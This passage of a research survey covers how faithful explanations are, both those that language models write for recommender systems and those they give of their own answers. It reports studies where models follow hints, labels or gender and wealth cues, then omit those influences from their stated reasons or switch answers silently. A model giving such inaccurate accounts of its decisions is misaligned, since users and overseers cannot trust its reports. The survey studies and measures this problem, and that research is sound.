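Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026), in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, included a recommender for which the true reason is obvious, because it ranks items purely by overall popularity. They compared a fixed template, which said that the item was popular, with explanations that a language model wrote. The same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then rated everything from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for music recommendations:

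| Explanation of a popular track | Transparency | Average of four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| Language model without user information | 1.96 | 2.53 |
| Language model with the user's profile and history | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| The same, written in the style of a critic | 3.40 | 4.18 |

The template gave the real reason but got almost the lowest possible rating for transparency. The biggest improvement came from giving the writer information about the user, which the recommender hadn't used. The judge saw the user's profile, the track and the explanation, but not how the recommender had chosen the track, so it couldn't recognise an invented personal reason. The film study by Wardatzky and colleagues suggests that people have the same difficulty.

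### FIRE: writing from SHAP values

An obvious remedy is to give the writer information from the ranker. FIRE, the system that Sani and colleagues built, does this in four steps:

1. A language model reads past reviews and extracts what each user needs and what each item offers.
2. The system groups these into categories, and counts how often each one appears and adds up the ratings that went with it.
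3. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the user's opinion of an item will be positive, neutral or negative.
4. SHAP attributes the prediction to the inputs, and a language model writes an explanation from those with the largest attributions.

This is clearly better than imitating reviews, because the explanation is based on the model that made the prediction. But it inherits SHAP's errors. For example, given user 1's SHAP values for film A's score, a language model could write "We put this first because you like documentaries and it's late", which gets the habit's effect on the ranking wrong.

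Writing the explanation can also introduce errors. Sani and colleagues want every explanation to connect a user's need to a feature of the item, such as a love of exercise to a hotel's gym. SHAP gives the need and the feature separate numbers, and a large number for the gym could simply reflect that everyone rates hotels with gyms higher. An explanation that connects the two would then describe a match that the model did not compute.

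Sani and colleagues require a good explanation to have several properties, including one they call faithfulness, which means that its tone should match the predicted rating. This rules out a gloomy explanation of a positive prediction but allows a cheerful one that gives the wrong reason.

### CALMRec: rejecting reasons that don't affect the score

In *CALMRec*, Zhan (2026) proposes a stricter rule. The system stores evidence about a user as short, labelled pieces, such as "budget outdoor gear", each linked to the item and feedback it came from. It measures each piece's influence as comprehensiveness does, by deleting the piece and seeing how far the item's ranking score falls. Only pieces whose influence exceeds a set threshold can go to the language model, which must cite the ones it uses. If deleting all the cited pieces doesn't lower the score, the system rejects the explanation or replaces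 it with a plain description of the item.

That would stop a recommender that ranks by popularity from giving personal reasons, but the rule tests the score instead of the ranking. The table shows what happens in the film example if the threshold is 0, and what would happen if the rule used film A's margin over film B:

| Evidence deleted | Film A's score | Rule using the score | Film A's margin | Rule using the margin |
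|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1: documentary habit | 3 → 2 | Accept | 1.5 → 3 | Reject |
| User 1: late hour | 3 → 1 | Accept | 1.5 → −1.5 | Accept |
| User 2: late hour | 3 → 3 | Reject | 1.5 → 1.5 | Reject |
| User 2: short sessions | 3 → 3 | Reject | 1.5 → 1.5 | Reject |
| User 2: both of these | 3 → 1 | Accept | 1.5 → −1.5 | Accept |

User 2 gets the worst result. CALMRec tests each piece of evidence separately before it writes the explanation, so it would discard both the late hour and the short sessions. Only the documentary habit would remain, and "because you watch documentaries" would pass the final check. The explanation would name the one input that counted against ranking film A first and omit the two that secured its place. Testing the margin, and testing evidence in pairs as well as individually, would fix this example.

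Zhan reports that deleting the cited evidence lowered the ranking score by an average of 0.18 across four checkpoints in a simulated user's history. This is weak support for the method, because the filter accepts only evidence whose removal lowers the score. It would be more useful to know how many explanations the filter rejects, and how far the score falls when the system deletes uncited evidence.

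### RecPIE: feeding the explanation back into the recommender

*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) describes RecPIE, a system that recommends places to visit. A language model writes explanations of why a person might like a place and why they might not. The system converts both explanations into numbers and uses them, along with the person's history and other information, to predict a rating. Training rewards the language model for explanations that make the predictions more accurate.

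The explanation therefore comes before the prediction and can affect it, unlike a post-hoc explanation. But the recommender might not use the text as a person would read it. Suppose the film service wrote "wants something calm" whenever it was late or recent sessions had been short. The recommender could learn to treat those words as a signal for z. The explanation would then improve the predictions and help cause the ranking, but a reader would be wrong to think that the system was selecting films for being calm.

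Wang and colleagues accept that a useful explanation need not be faithful, so they test faithfulness separately in Appendix K. One test removes a place that the explanation names from the user's history, and compares the effect with that of removing a place it doesn't name. If H is the history, Z the explanation, h a named place and u an unnamed one, the result is

$$\frac{D_{\text{mention}}}{D_{\text{other}}} = \frac{\text{average of } |\hat y(H \setminus \{h\}, Z) - \hat y(H, Z)|}{\text{average of } |\hat y(H \setminus \{u\}, Z) - \hat y(H, Z)|}$$

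Another test replaces one place in the history with a place that somebody else visited and generates a new explanation. It then measures whether larger changes in the explanation go with larger changes in the prediction. The results were:

| Method | Effect of named places relative to others | Pearson correlation of changes | Spearman correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecPIE | 1.71 | 0.798 | 0.783 |
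| TallRec | 1.49 | 0.801 | 0.791 |
| ExpCTR | 1.35 | 0.734 | 0.723 |
| LLM2ER-EQR | 1.16 | 0.748 | 0.745 |
| PETER | 1.04 | 0.644 | 0.623 |

The ratio of 1.71 is decent evidence that RecPIE tends to name places that matter. It may understate how much they matter, because the explanation still names a place after the researchers remove that place from the history. For PETER, one of the systems trained to imitate reviews, the named places mattered hardly more than the others.

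Still, removing an unnamed place changed RecPIE's prediction 58% as much as removing a named one, so the explanations leave out a lot of what affects the prediction. The ratio also ignores whether a factor raises or lowers the score. For user 1, deleting the late hour changes film A's score by 2 and deleting the documentary habit changes it by 1. "We chose this because it's late" and "We chose this even though it's late" would therefore both get a ratio of 2.

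The correlations are harder to interpret because the recommender receives both the new history and the new explanation. A large change in the explanation's text tends to change the prediction regardless of what the text means, so some of RecPIE's correlation probably comes from its design. TallRec also did slightly better on this test.

In a third test, RecPIE predicted ratings well for people and places missing from its training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish faithfulness, and they describe all three tests as necessary conditions. A more direct test would keep the history fixed and change only the reason in the explanation. If the explanation says that a person likes Japanese food, changing "Japanese" to "Italian" should lower the predicted rating of a Japanese restaurant.

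### Grounding the text in the model's parameters

*Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* (Leng, Liu and Ruiz, 2026) takes the evidence for an explanation from inside the recommender. The recommender links similar restaurants in a network, and attention weights set how much each one influences another. To explain a recommendation, it selects restaurants with large weights that the user rated highly, along with the features that contributed most to those weights. A language model then writes the explanation from this list.

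The language model also has to list the restaurants and features it used, so that a program can check that they were all in the prompt. This is a good defence against made-up evidence, but it can't catch a false claim about how the evidence affected the recommendation if the claim mentions only restaurants and features from the prompt.

The link between the features and the recommendation is weaker than "parameter-grounded" suggests. If $x_i$ lists the features of one restaurant and $x_k$ those of a neighbour in the network, the model first computes a raw attention score:

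$$\tilde e_{k \to i} = \text{FR}_{\text{self}}^\top x_i + \text{FR}_{\text{nb}}^\top x_k$$

The FR vectors contain a fixed number for each feature, so the contributions add up exactly. Leng and colleagues note in their proof that the contributions no longer add up exactly after the next step, which leaves positive scores unchanged and shrinks negative ones.

In an invented example, serving Japanese food adds 1 to a neighbour's raw score and being expensive subtracts 2, which gives −1. The next step shrinks negative scores to a fifth, so the result is −0.2. Without the high price, the result would have been 1, so the price lowered it by 1.2 instead of 2. Without the Japanese food, it would have been −0.4, so the food raised it by only 0.2. The price was twice as important as the food in the raw score, but six times as important after the shrinking step.

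The model then turns the scores into weights and combines the neighbours' information to predict a rating. A feature can therefore explain why a neighbour received a large weight without explaining why the recommended restaurant got a high rating. The neighbour might have lowered that rating. As in the dispute over attention weights, someone would have to remove the neighbour or feature and run the model again to see how it affected the prediction.

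Leng and colleagues' most elaborate version generates several plans and explanations and has a language model rate them for qualities such as persuasiveness and trust. With three neighbours, three plans and three explanations, one recommendation takes 22 language model calls. The ratings penalise unsupported evidence but otherwise favour explanations that sound good. The accompanying experiment with 1,363 people also measured perceptions, such as whether an explanation increased their confidence in the system.

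Another version puts the selected evidence into a fixed template and needs no language model. Leng and colleagues call it a worst-case lower bound on the explanations' fidelity. If fidelity means faithfulness, that seems backwards, because a template can't add a claim that its designer didn't write. A service whose main goal is faithful explanations could use the template and apply Zhan's deletion rule to the margin before showing the result.

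## Language models explaining their own answers

Many people now ask a language model which film to watch or which hotel to book. The model both makes the choice and writes the reason for it, so this reason is a self-explanation.

Suppose the film service replaces its recommender with a language model. The service gives the model the three facts about user 1 and a description of each film, then asks it to choose one and explain why. Unlike the models that write explanations in FIRE and CALMRec, this model makes the choice itself. The network that responded to the late hour also writes the explanation, so it could draw on the same internal signals.

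Ordinary training does little to make a language model's explanations faithful. The model first learns to predict text written by people, which includes many reasons for liking a film. Developers then train it to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. If the model recommends a film "because you enjoy documentaries", a grader can judge whether that reason sounds sensible, but can't see whether the user's interest in documentaries affected the recommendation.

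### Reasons written before and after the answer

If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have caused the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and this reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can influence the answer. But the original prompt is still part of the input too, and it can influence the answer in ways the reasoning leaves out. A model could write three sentences about documentaries and then choose film A because of the late hour, which it never mentioned.

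Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish explanatory faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision) from causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the written reasoning). Reasoning can have causal faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness. For example, the late hour might lead the model to write that film A has better reviews, and this sentence might then lead it to choose film A. The answer would depend on the reasoning even though the reasoning leaves out the late hour.

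Early evidence of such omissions came from Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing cues to prompts and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that newer models, trained to reason at length, also often failed to mention hints that had clearly influenced their answers. These tests work only when a model follows the hint, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes following hints as an increasingly uncommon failure. If a model ignores every hint, the tests can't show whether its other explanations are faithful.

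### Comparing what matters with what the model mentions

A more general approach is to change ordinary parts of a question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

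Their method turns this comparison into a score:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages.
2. The helper rewrites the question several times, each time changing or removing one concept.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. The researchers estimate how much each concept affects the answers and how often the explanations cite it.

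If x is the question, C a concept with the value c, and P(Y | x) the model's distribution of answers, the causal effect is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathbb{C}'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{C}'$ contains the concept's other possible values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. The faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

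$$\mathcal{F}(x)=\mathrm{Corr}\bigl(\mathrm{CE}(x,\cdot),\,\mathrm{EE}(x,\cdot)\bigr)$$

Estimates from fifty answers are noisy, and a question may contain only three concepts. Matton and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model to the whole dataset, so that the estimates for one question also use data from similar questions.

They tested three models, all now several generations old, on 30 questions designed to expose social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% intervals:

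| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model did best on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model must say who is "generally incompetent" or answer "undetermined".

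| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had made it refuse to choose, probably because of training against stereotyping, and its explanations left this out. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was now the rich one, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him. Its explanations also left out this bias.

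GPT-3.5 nevertheless scores 0.72 on this question, because the men's tasks had the largest effect and its explanations always cited them. The correlation can therefore be high even when the explanations have a serious omission. Claude's score of 0.45 is harder to explain, because all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, leaving almost no variation to correlate with its explanations. The score probably comes mostly from the other questions in the dataset.

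Claude's explanations had similar omissions on the medical questions. In a case about a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32). Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental status, though they always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

This method tests which inputs mattered but not whether they made the answer more or less likely, because the divergence is never negative. Suppose the language model at the film service chooses film A for user 1 with a probability of 0.8. Without the late hour, the probability falls to 0.3, and without the documentary habit it rises to 0.95. The effects are 0.58 and 0.09, both positive. An explanation that cites the habit as a reason for choosing film A gets credit because the habit had some effect, even though it made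 film A less likely. Changing one concept at a time would also miss redundant inputs such as user 2's late hour and short sessions.

### Stated reasons in recommendations

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for hotel recommendations, using 35,223 stated reasons from several language models. For every model, the attributes it cited more often also tended to matter more to its choices, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85.

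The exceptions, which would matter to a traveller, were list position and brand. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the importance the researchers estimated from the choices, but appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. Brand accounted for 2.0%, yet one model mentioned it in up to 55% of its reasons. This is roughly what one would expect from text that imitates good reasons, since brand is a respectable reason for choosing a hotel and being near the top of the list sounds like a silly one.

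Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each with four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted a simple formula to each model's earlier choices and used it to identify the attribute that most favoured the predicted choice. The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute it identified matched the one the model named only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula, which got about a fifth of the choices wrong. The match rate was still well above the roughly 25% expected if the models had named attributes at random.

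### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues start from the premise that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, reading it should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

They took seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and turned each record into a question. For each question, they found related records that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted how the model under test would answer the related question, once knowing only its original answer and once with its explanation as well. The normalised simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

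$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

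Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Explanations were highly misleading in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the small Qwen3 0.6B. Most of the large models fell between 6% and 8%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

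Protected characteristics weren't usually the cause of misleading explanations, though. When models predicted income, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant information, which is less troubling than hiding a bias.

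Part of the shortfall comes from inconsistency rather than from the explanations, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly. To measure this, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the highest NSG any predictor could reach. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 77.8% and the measured value was 35.6%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for 22.2 of the 64.4 points between the measured value and a perfect score, or about 34%. For Gemma 3 27B, whose limit was 91.0%, the share is about 14%.

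### Predictive help is not the same as faithfulness

A helpful explanation might contain only sensible guesses. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families:

| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
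| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The evidence is decent, since each family's advantage is statistically clear. But an explanation from a different model supplied 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the predictive help comes from what another model can work out from the question and the answer, such as the usual reasons for predicting heart disease.

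Real data also makes some false explanations look faithful. If night mode is on exactly when it's late, "I chose film A because night mode is on" predicts the model's choices as well as "because it's late", even if night mode has no effect on them. Related cases can differ in two features, so some will differ in both night mode and time of day, but none will differ in only one of them. Telling the two explanations apart would require an artificial case, such as night mode being on at noon, and Mayne and colleagues wanted to avoid such unnatural inputs.

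Claims about latent states have the same problem. The explanation "The system inferred that you want something short" would help an observer predict the outputs of both the original film recommender and the table of scores that could replace it, but it is true only of the recommender.

A faithful explanation can also have no predictive value. An observer who already expects high glucose to raise a diabetes prediction learns nothing from being correctly told that it does.

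However, this test handles effect directions better than the correlation in *Walk the Talk?*. If the film service tells an observer that user 1's documentary habit put film A ahead, the observer may predict that film B would win without the habit. In fact, film A still wins without it, so the explanation scores lower for getting the direction wrong.

### Planting errors in the reasoning

For reasoning written before the answer, researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, built a benchmark of 7,186 problems, each with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They inserted the argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They count the model as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

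- Without the planted argument, its reasoning and answer support the same option, or it openly justifies any change of position.
- The same is true with the planted argument.
- The planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, its answer, or both.

The twelve open models failed on 49.7% of the problems that qualified for the test. Pass rates ranged from 26% for Magistral Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument. For example, a model's reasoning might support the wrong option while its answer switches to the right one without explanation. Mathematics and coding had the lowest pass rates, at 28% and 24%, and legal questions had the highest, at 70%.

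The silent switches are good evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because the written argument doesn't lead to the answer. The third condition is harder to defend. A model that points out the planted error and returns to its original answer fails, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. A careful reasoner should do the same, so the 49.7% probably overstates the problem.

This may also explain why two results on training appear to conflict. Han and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct answers and format, lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Mayne and colleagues' early results on Olmo 3, however, suggest that faithfulness may rise during the later stages of training. A model that learns to recover from bad arguments will do worse at following planted ones, but its explanations could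 still become more useful for predicting its answers.

The benchmark can't show which parts of the question a model used, because a model could follow its written reasoning perfectly even if that reasoning omits the input that led to it.

### Irrelevant labels and model judges

Companies often use language models to judge other models' work. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether labels change the verdicts and explanations of five small open models acting as judges. In most experiments, the judges compared two summaries by the same language model that had the same meaning but different wording. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarising program, then swapped or changed the labels but not the summaries.

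The judges first gave verdicts based on swapped labels. When the researchers then revealed the true labels, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. This fell to between 5% and 22% under a stricter procedure, in which the judge wrote notes with quotations on each summary, scored the summaries from those notes alone, and only then gave a verdict.

This is strong evidence that labels influenced verdicts, although Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their evidence on the explanations is weaker. They report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81, measured as (1 − cosine similarity)/2, even when the verdict stayed the same. A value of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5, which would mean that the vectors for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts pointed in largely opposite directions. That seems unlikely, so the figures may contain an error.

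Tapwal and colleagues also treat any change in an explanation as a fault, and they call stability under changed labels necessary for reliable explanations. That requirement is reasonable for choosing a judge but too strict as a test of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a label-driven verdict should change with the label. For example, a judge swayed by a label might say, "I preferred the first summary because a language model wrote it." That explanation would be faithful even though the reason is a terrible one.

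### Models with known decision weights

All these studies have to estimate what influenced the model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, instead trained influences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height. Macbeth always chose the option with the higher total:

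$$\text{Score}(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute i, on a common scale. The models trained on 50 choices for each character and never saw the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense couldn't reveal them.

The researchers then estimated the weights each model used from its new choices. In separate conversations, where the model couldn't look back at those choices, they asked it how heavily it weighted each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the ones the trained model used:

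| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training used correct reports for half of the characters, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences that the experiment hadn't trained into the models, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

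This is the most direct test of a self-explanation's inputs and effect directions, because each weight has a known attribute and a sign. The correlation reflects both direction and size, but it can be roughly converted into how often the model gets the sign right. If both sets of weights followed a bell curve around zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean the sign was right about 68% of the time, and 0.74 would mean about 77%. Even the better models' explanations would often present an attribute as helping when it hurt. The reports also describe a character's general preferences, so they don't show which attribute decided a particular choice.

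A follow-up suggests that good decisions can come long before good reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on similar choices. After 1,000 training steps, the weights that a 32-billion-parameter model used had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it used. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on reports. (The accurate version also relied more on the same internal components for choosing and reporting.)

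The smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became accurate. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation ended up negative, so they tended to report higher weights where the weights they used were lower. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this, but it means we can't infer from a model's good decisions that its account of them is right.

### Stored knowledge and self-observation

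An accurate report doesn't show that the model observed its own decision. Training on Macbeth's choices could also have taught it a description of Macbeth, which it then repeats. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that research on introspection often overlooks such alternatives. They re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal signals. Simple classifiers given only the input words did just as well, so the models could have made their predictions without using those signals.

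The faithfulness of a model's report depends more on whether it is true than on how the model arrived at it. But a stored description could become outdated if the model's behaviour changes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some reassurance, because models trained to explain themselves described their current behaviour better than the fixed explanations in their training data did, even though nobody had trained them on the changes.

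There is also evidence that language models have information about themselves that outsiders can't easily get. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested, among other things, whether trained models could explain what happens when researchers remove part of the input. Models explained their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the other models were more capable.

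A model that can predict what influenced its answer may still not mention it when explaining that answer. Cheah and colleagues inserted words or phrases into questions and recorded whether each insertion changed the model's answer. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report could change the apparent motive from kindness to taking credit. Training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to predict which insertions had changed their answers raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects from near zero to over 0.66. When asked to explain their answers, however, the trained models still had trouble mentioning the insertions that had changed them.

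Cheah and colleagues therefore rewarded the explanations directly. If I is 1 when the insertion changed the answer, and M is 1 when the explanation mentions it, the reward is

$$r=\mathbb{1}[M=I]$$

A model can't earn a high reward by mentioning everything, because it loses the reward whenever it cites an insertion that made no difference. After this training, the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.664 on datasets like those used in training and 0.691 on unfamiliar ones. The training carried over only weakly to other kinds of insertion. The reward doesn't depend on the direction of an effect, so if the late hour changed the model's choice to film A, an explanation that listed the late hour as a point against film A would still earn the full reward.

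## Whether the tests themselves can be trusted

Most of the tests so far remove an input by replacing it with a reference value. For the film recommender, that value has been 0, which works because 0 means "no", an ordinary answer to each of its three yes/no questions.

Suppose the service recorded the hour instead, from 0 to 23, and the recommender counted any hour from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. as late. An engineer who tried to remove the hour from a midday user's record by setting it to 0 would actually be changing it to midnight. If the user's recent sessions had been long, film A's score would rise by two points, and the midday hour would seem to have been lowering it.

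The best reference value depends on what the explanation is about. A credit refusal notice explains why a lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison with an approved applicant close to the threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its original example uses a stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every input. Someone whose income was high enough for approval, but below that percentile, could then read that their income had counted against them.

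### Inputs the model has never met

A replacement can also create an input unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the film service records night mode, N, which is on exactly when it's late, and training happens to leave an odd term in film A's score:

$$\text{Film A} = D + 2z - 5\,|L - N|$$

The last term is 0 for every real user, so nothing in training would have removed it. Here is what happens when an engineer tests user 1:

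| Set to 0 | Film A's score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| Late hour (L) | −4 | 7 |
| Night mode (N) | −2 | 5 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

Only the first and last rows describe people who could exist. Changing one input at a time would make night mode appear to be worth five points, although it has never changed a real user's score. For the same reason, someone can build a model so that explanations based on altered inputs are wrong about what it uses for real inputs.

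Blanks seem to do similar damage in trained networks. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, replaced randomly chosen parts of images with zeros in small steps, up to about half of the image. On average, this caused 76% of the accuracy loss from blanking out the whole image, compared with 53% for a replacement that changed the pixels less drastically. A large fall in accuracy after a deletion is therefore weak evidence about an explanation unless researchers compare it with the fall from a random deletion of the same size.

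### Retraining and realistic replacements

One remedy is to train a model on inputs with blanks in them. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, researchers blank out the features that an explanation method ranks highest, in both the training and test data. They then train a new model and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, those features contained information that the new model couldn't get from the remaining features.

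The main problem is that ROAR tests a different model. If researchers blanked out the late hour in the original film recommender's data, a new recommender could learn to use night mode and do just as well. The late hour would then seem not to matter, even though the original recommender used it and ignored night mode. The shape of the blanked-out area can also reveal the answer. If a method highlights the outline of a bird, blanking out those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new model can learn to recognise. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. It rates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't check the explanation one user received.

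Another approach fills the gap with realistic values. ROAD, a later method, estimates each missing value from its neighbours and adds some noise. Hsieh and colleagues adapted it to brain recordings by replacing an electrode's signal with a weighted average of the eight electrodes around it. This needs no retraining, but the neighbours may contain the same information as the missing signal, so the replacement can restore what the test was supposed to remove and make an important input look unimportant. Researchers can also fill the gap with a generative model, but then the result depends on that model too.

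Deleting words from a text leaves broken sentences. Some language models are trained to fill in blanks, but the training data of a model that only predicts the next word may not include any. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, therefore propose testing attributions for such models with altered versions of a text instead of deletions. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching to compare what drives a model's answer with what drives its explanation, and presents this as a way to avoid unfamiliar inputs. This helps with the text, but patching can put a model in an internal state it would never otherwise reach, so the test may still put the model in unfamiliar conditions.

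### AIM and its results

Hsieh and colleagues' own remedy, Adversarial Information Masking (AIM), replaces features with values chosen to damage the prediction. It works like this:

1. Make a copy of the input and change all of it by small amounts, in the directions that hurt the model's prediction most. Allow just enough change to bring the model's accuracy on such copies down to about chance.
2. Copy the changed values of the highest-ranked features into the original input, a few more at each step, and record the accuracy.
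3. Repeat this starting with the lowest-ranked features.

If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall faster in step 2 than in step 3. For K steps, the size of the difference is

$$\text{Gap}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{Acc}(x_k^{\text{lowest first}})-\text{Acc}(x_k^{\text{highest first}})}{\text{Acc}(x)-\text{Acc}(x^{\text{all replaced}})}$$

Researchers can calculate the same gap with zeros or interpolated values as the replacements. A random ranking gives them a simple check, because its gap should be 0. The results for random rankings were:

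| Data | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Sound waves | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Sound, by frequency and time | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| Brain signals, by electrode | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| Brain signals, by time | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| Brain signals, by frequency | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

AIM's error stays close to 0 throughout. Using zeros works equally well on images and sound but badly on brain signals. Interpolation has its largest error on sound represented by frequency and time.

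The choice of replacement also changed which explanation method scored best. In all six rows, the best method under AIM differed from the best under either of the other two replacements, which agreed with each other in four rows. On sound by frequency and time, the plain gradient had the largest gap of any method under interpolation (0.657), but its gap under AIM was 0.003, hardly better than a random ranking. A published claim that one method is the most faithful could therefore depend entirely on which replacement the researchers used.

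Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the order of removal changed the ranking of the explanation methods. Rankings were most consistent with AIM in 30 of 48 combinations of data and model, with interpolation in 10, and with zeros in 8. For one network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the two orders gave largely opposite rankings with zeros (a correlation of −0.62). Consistency is only weak support for AIM because a biased test can also be consistent, as Hsieh and colleagues note. They haven't yet tried AIM on models whose important inputs are known.

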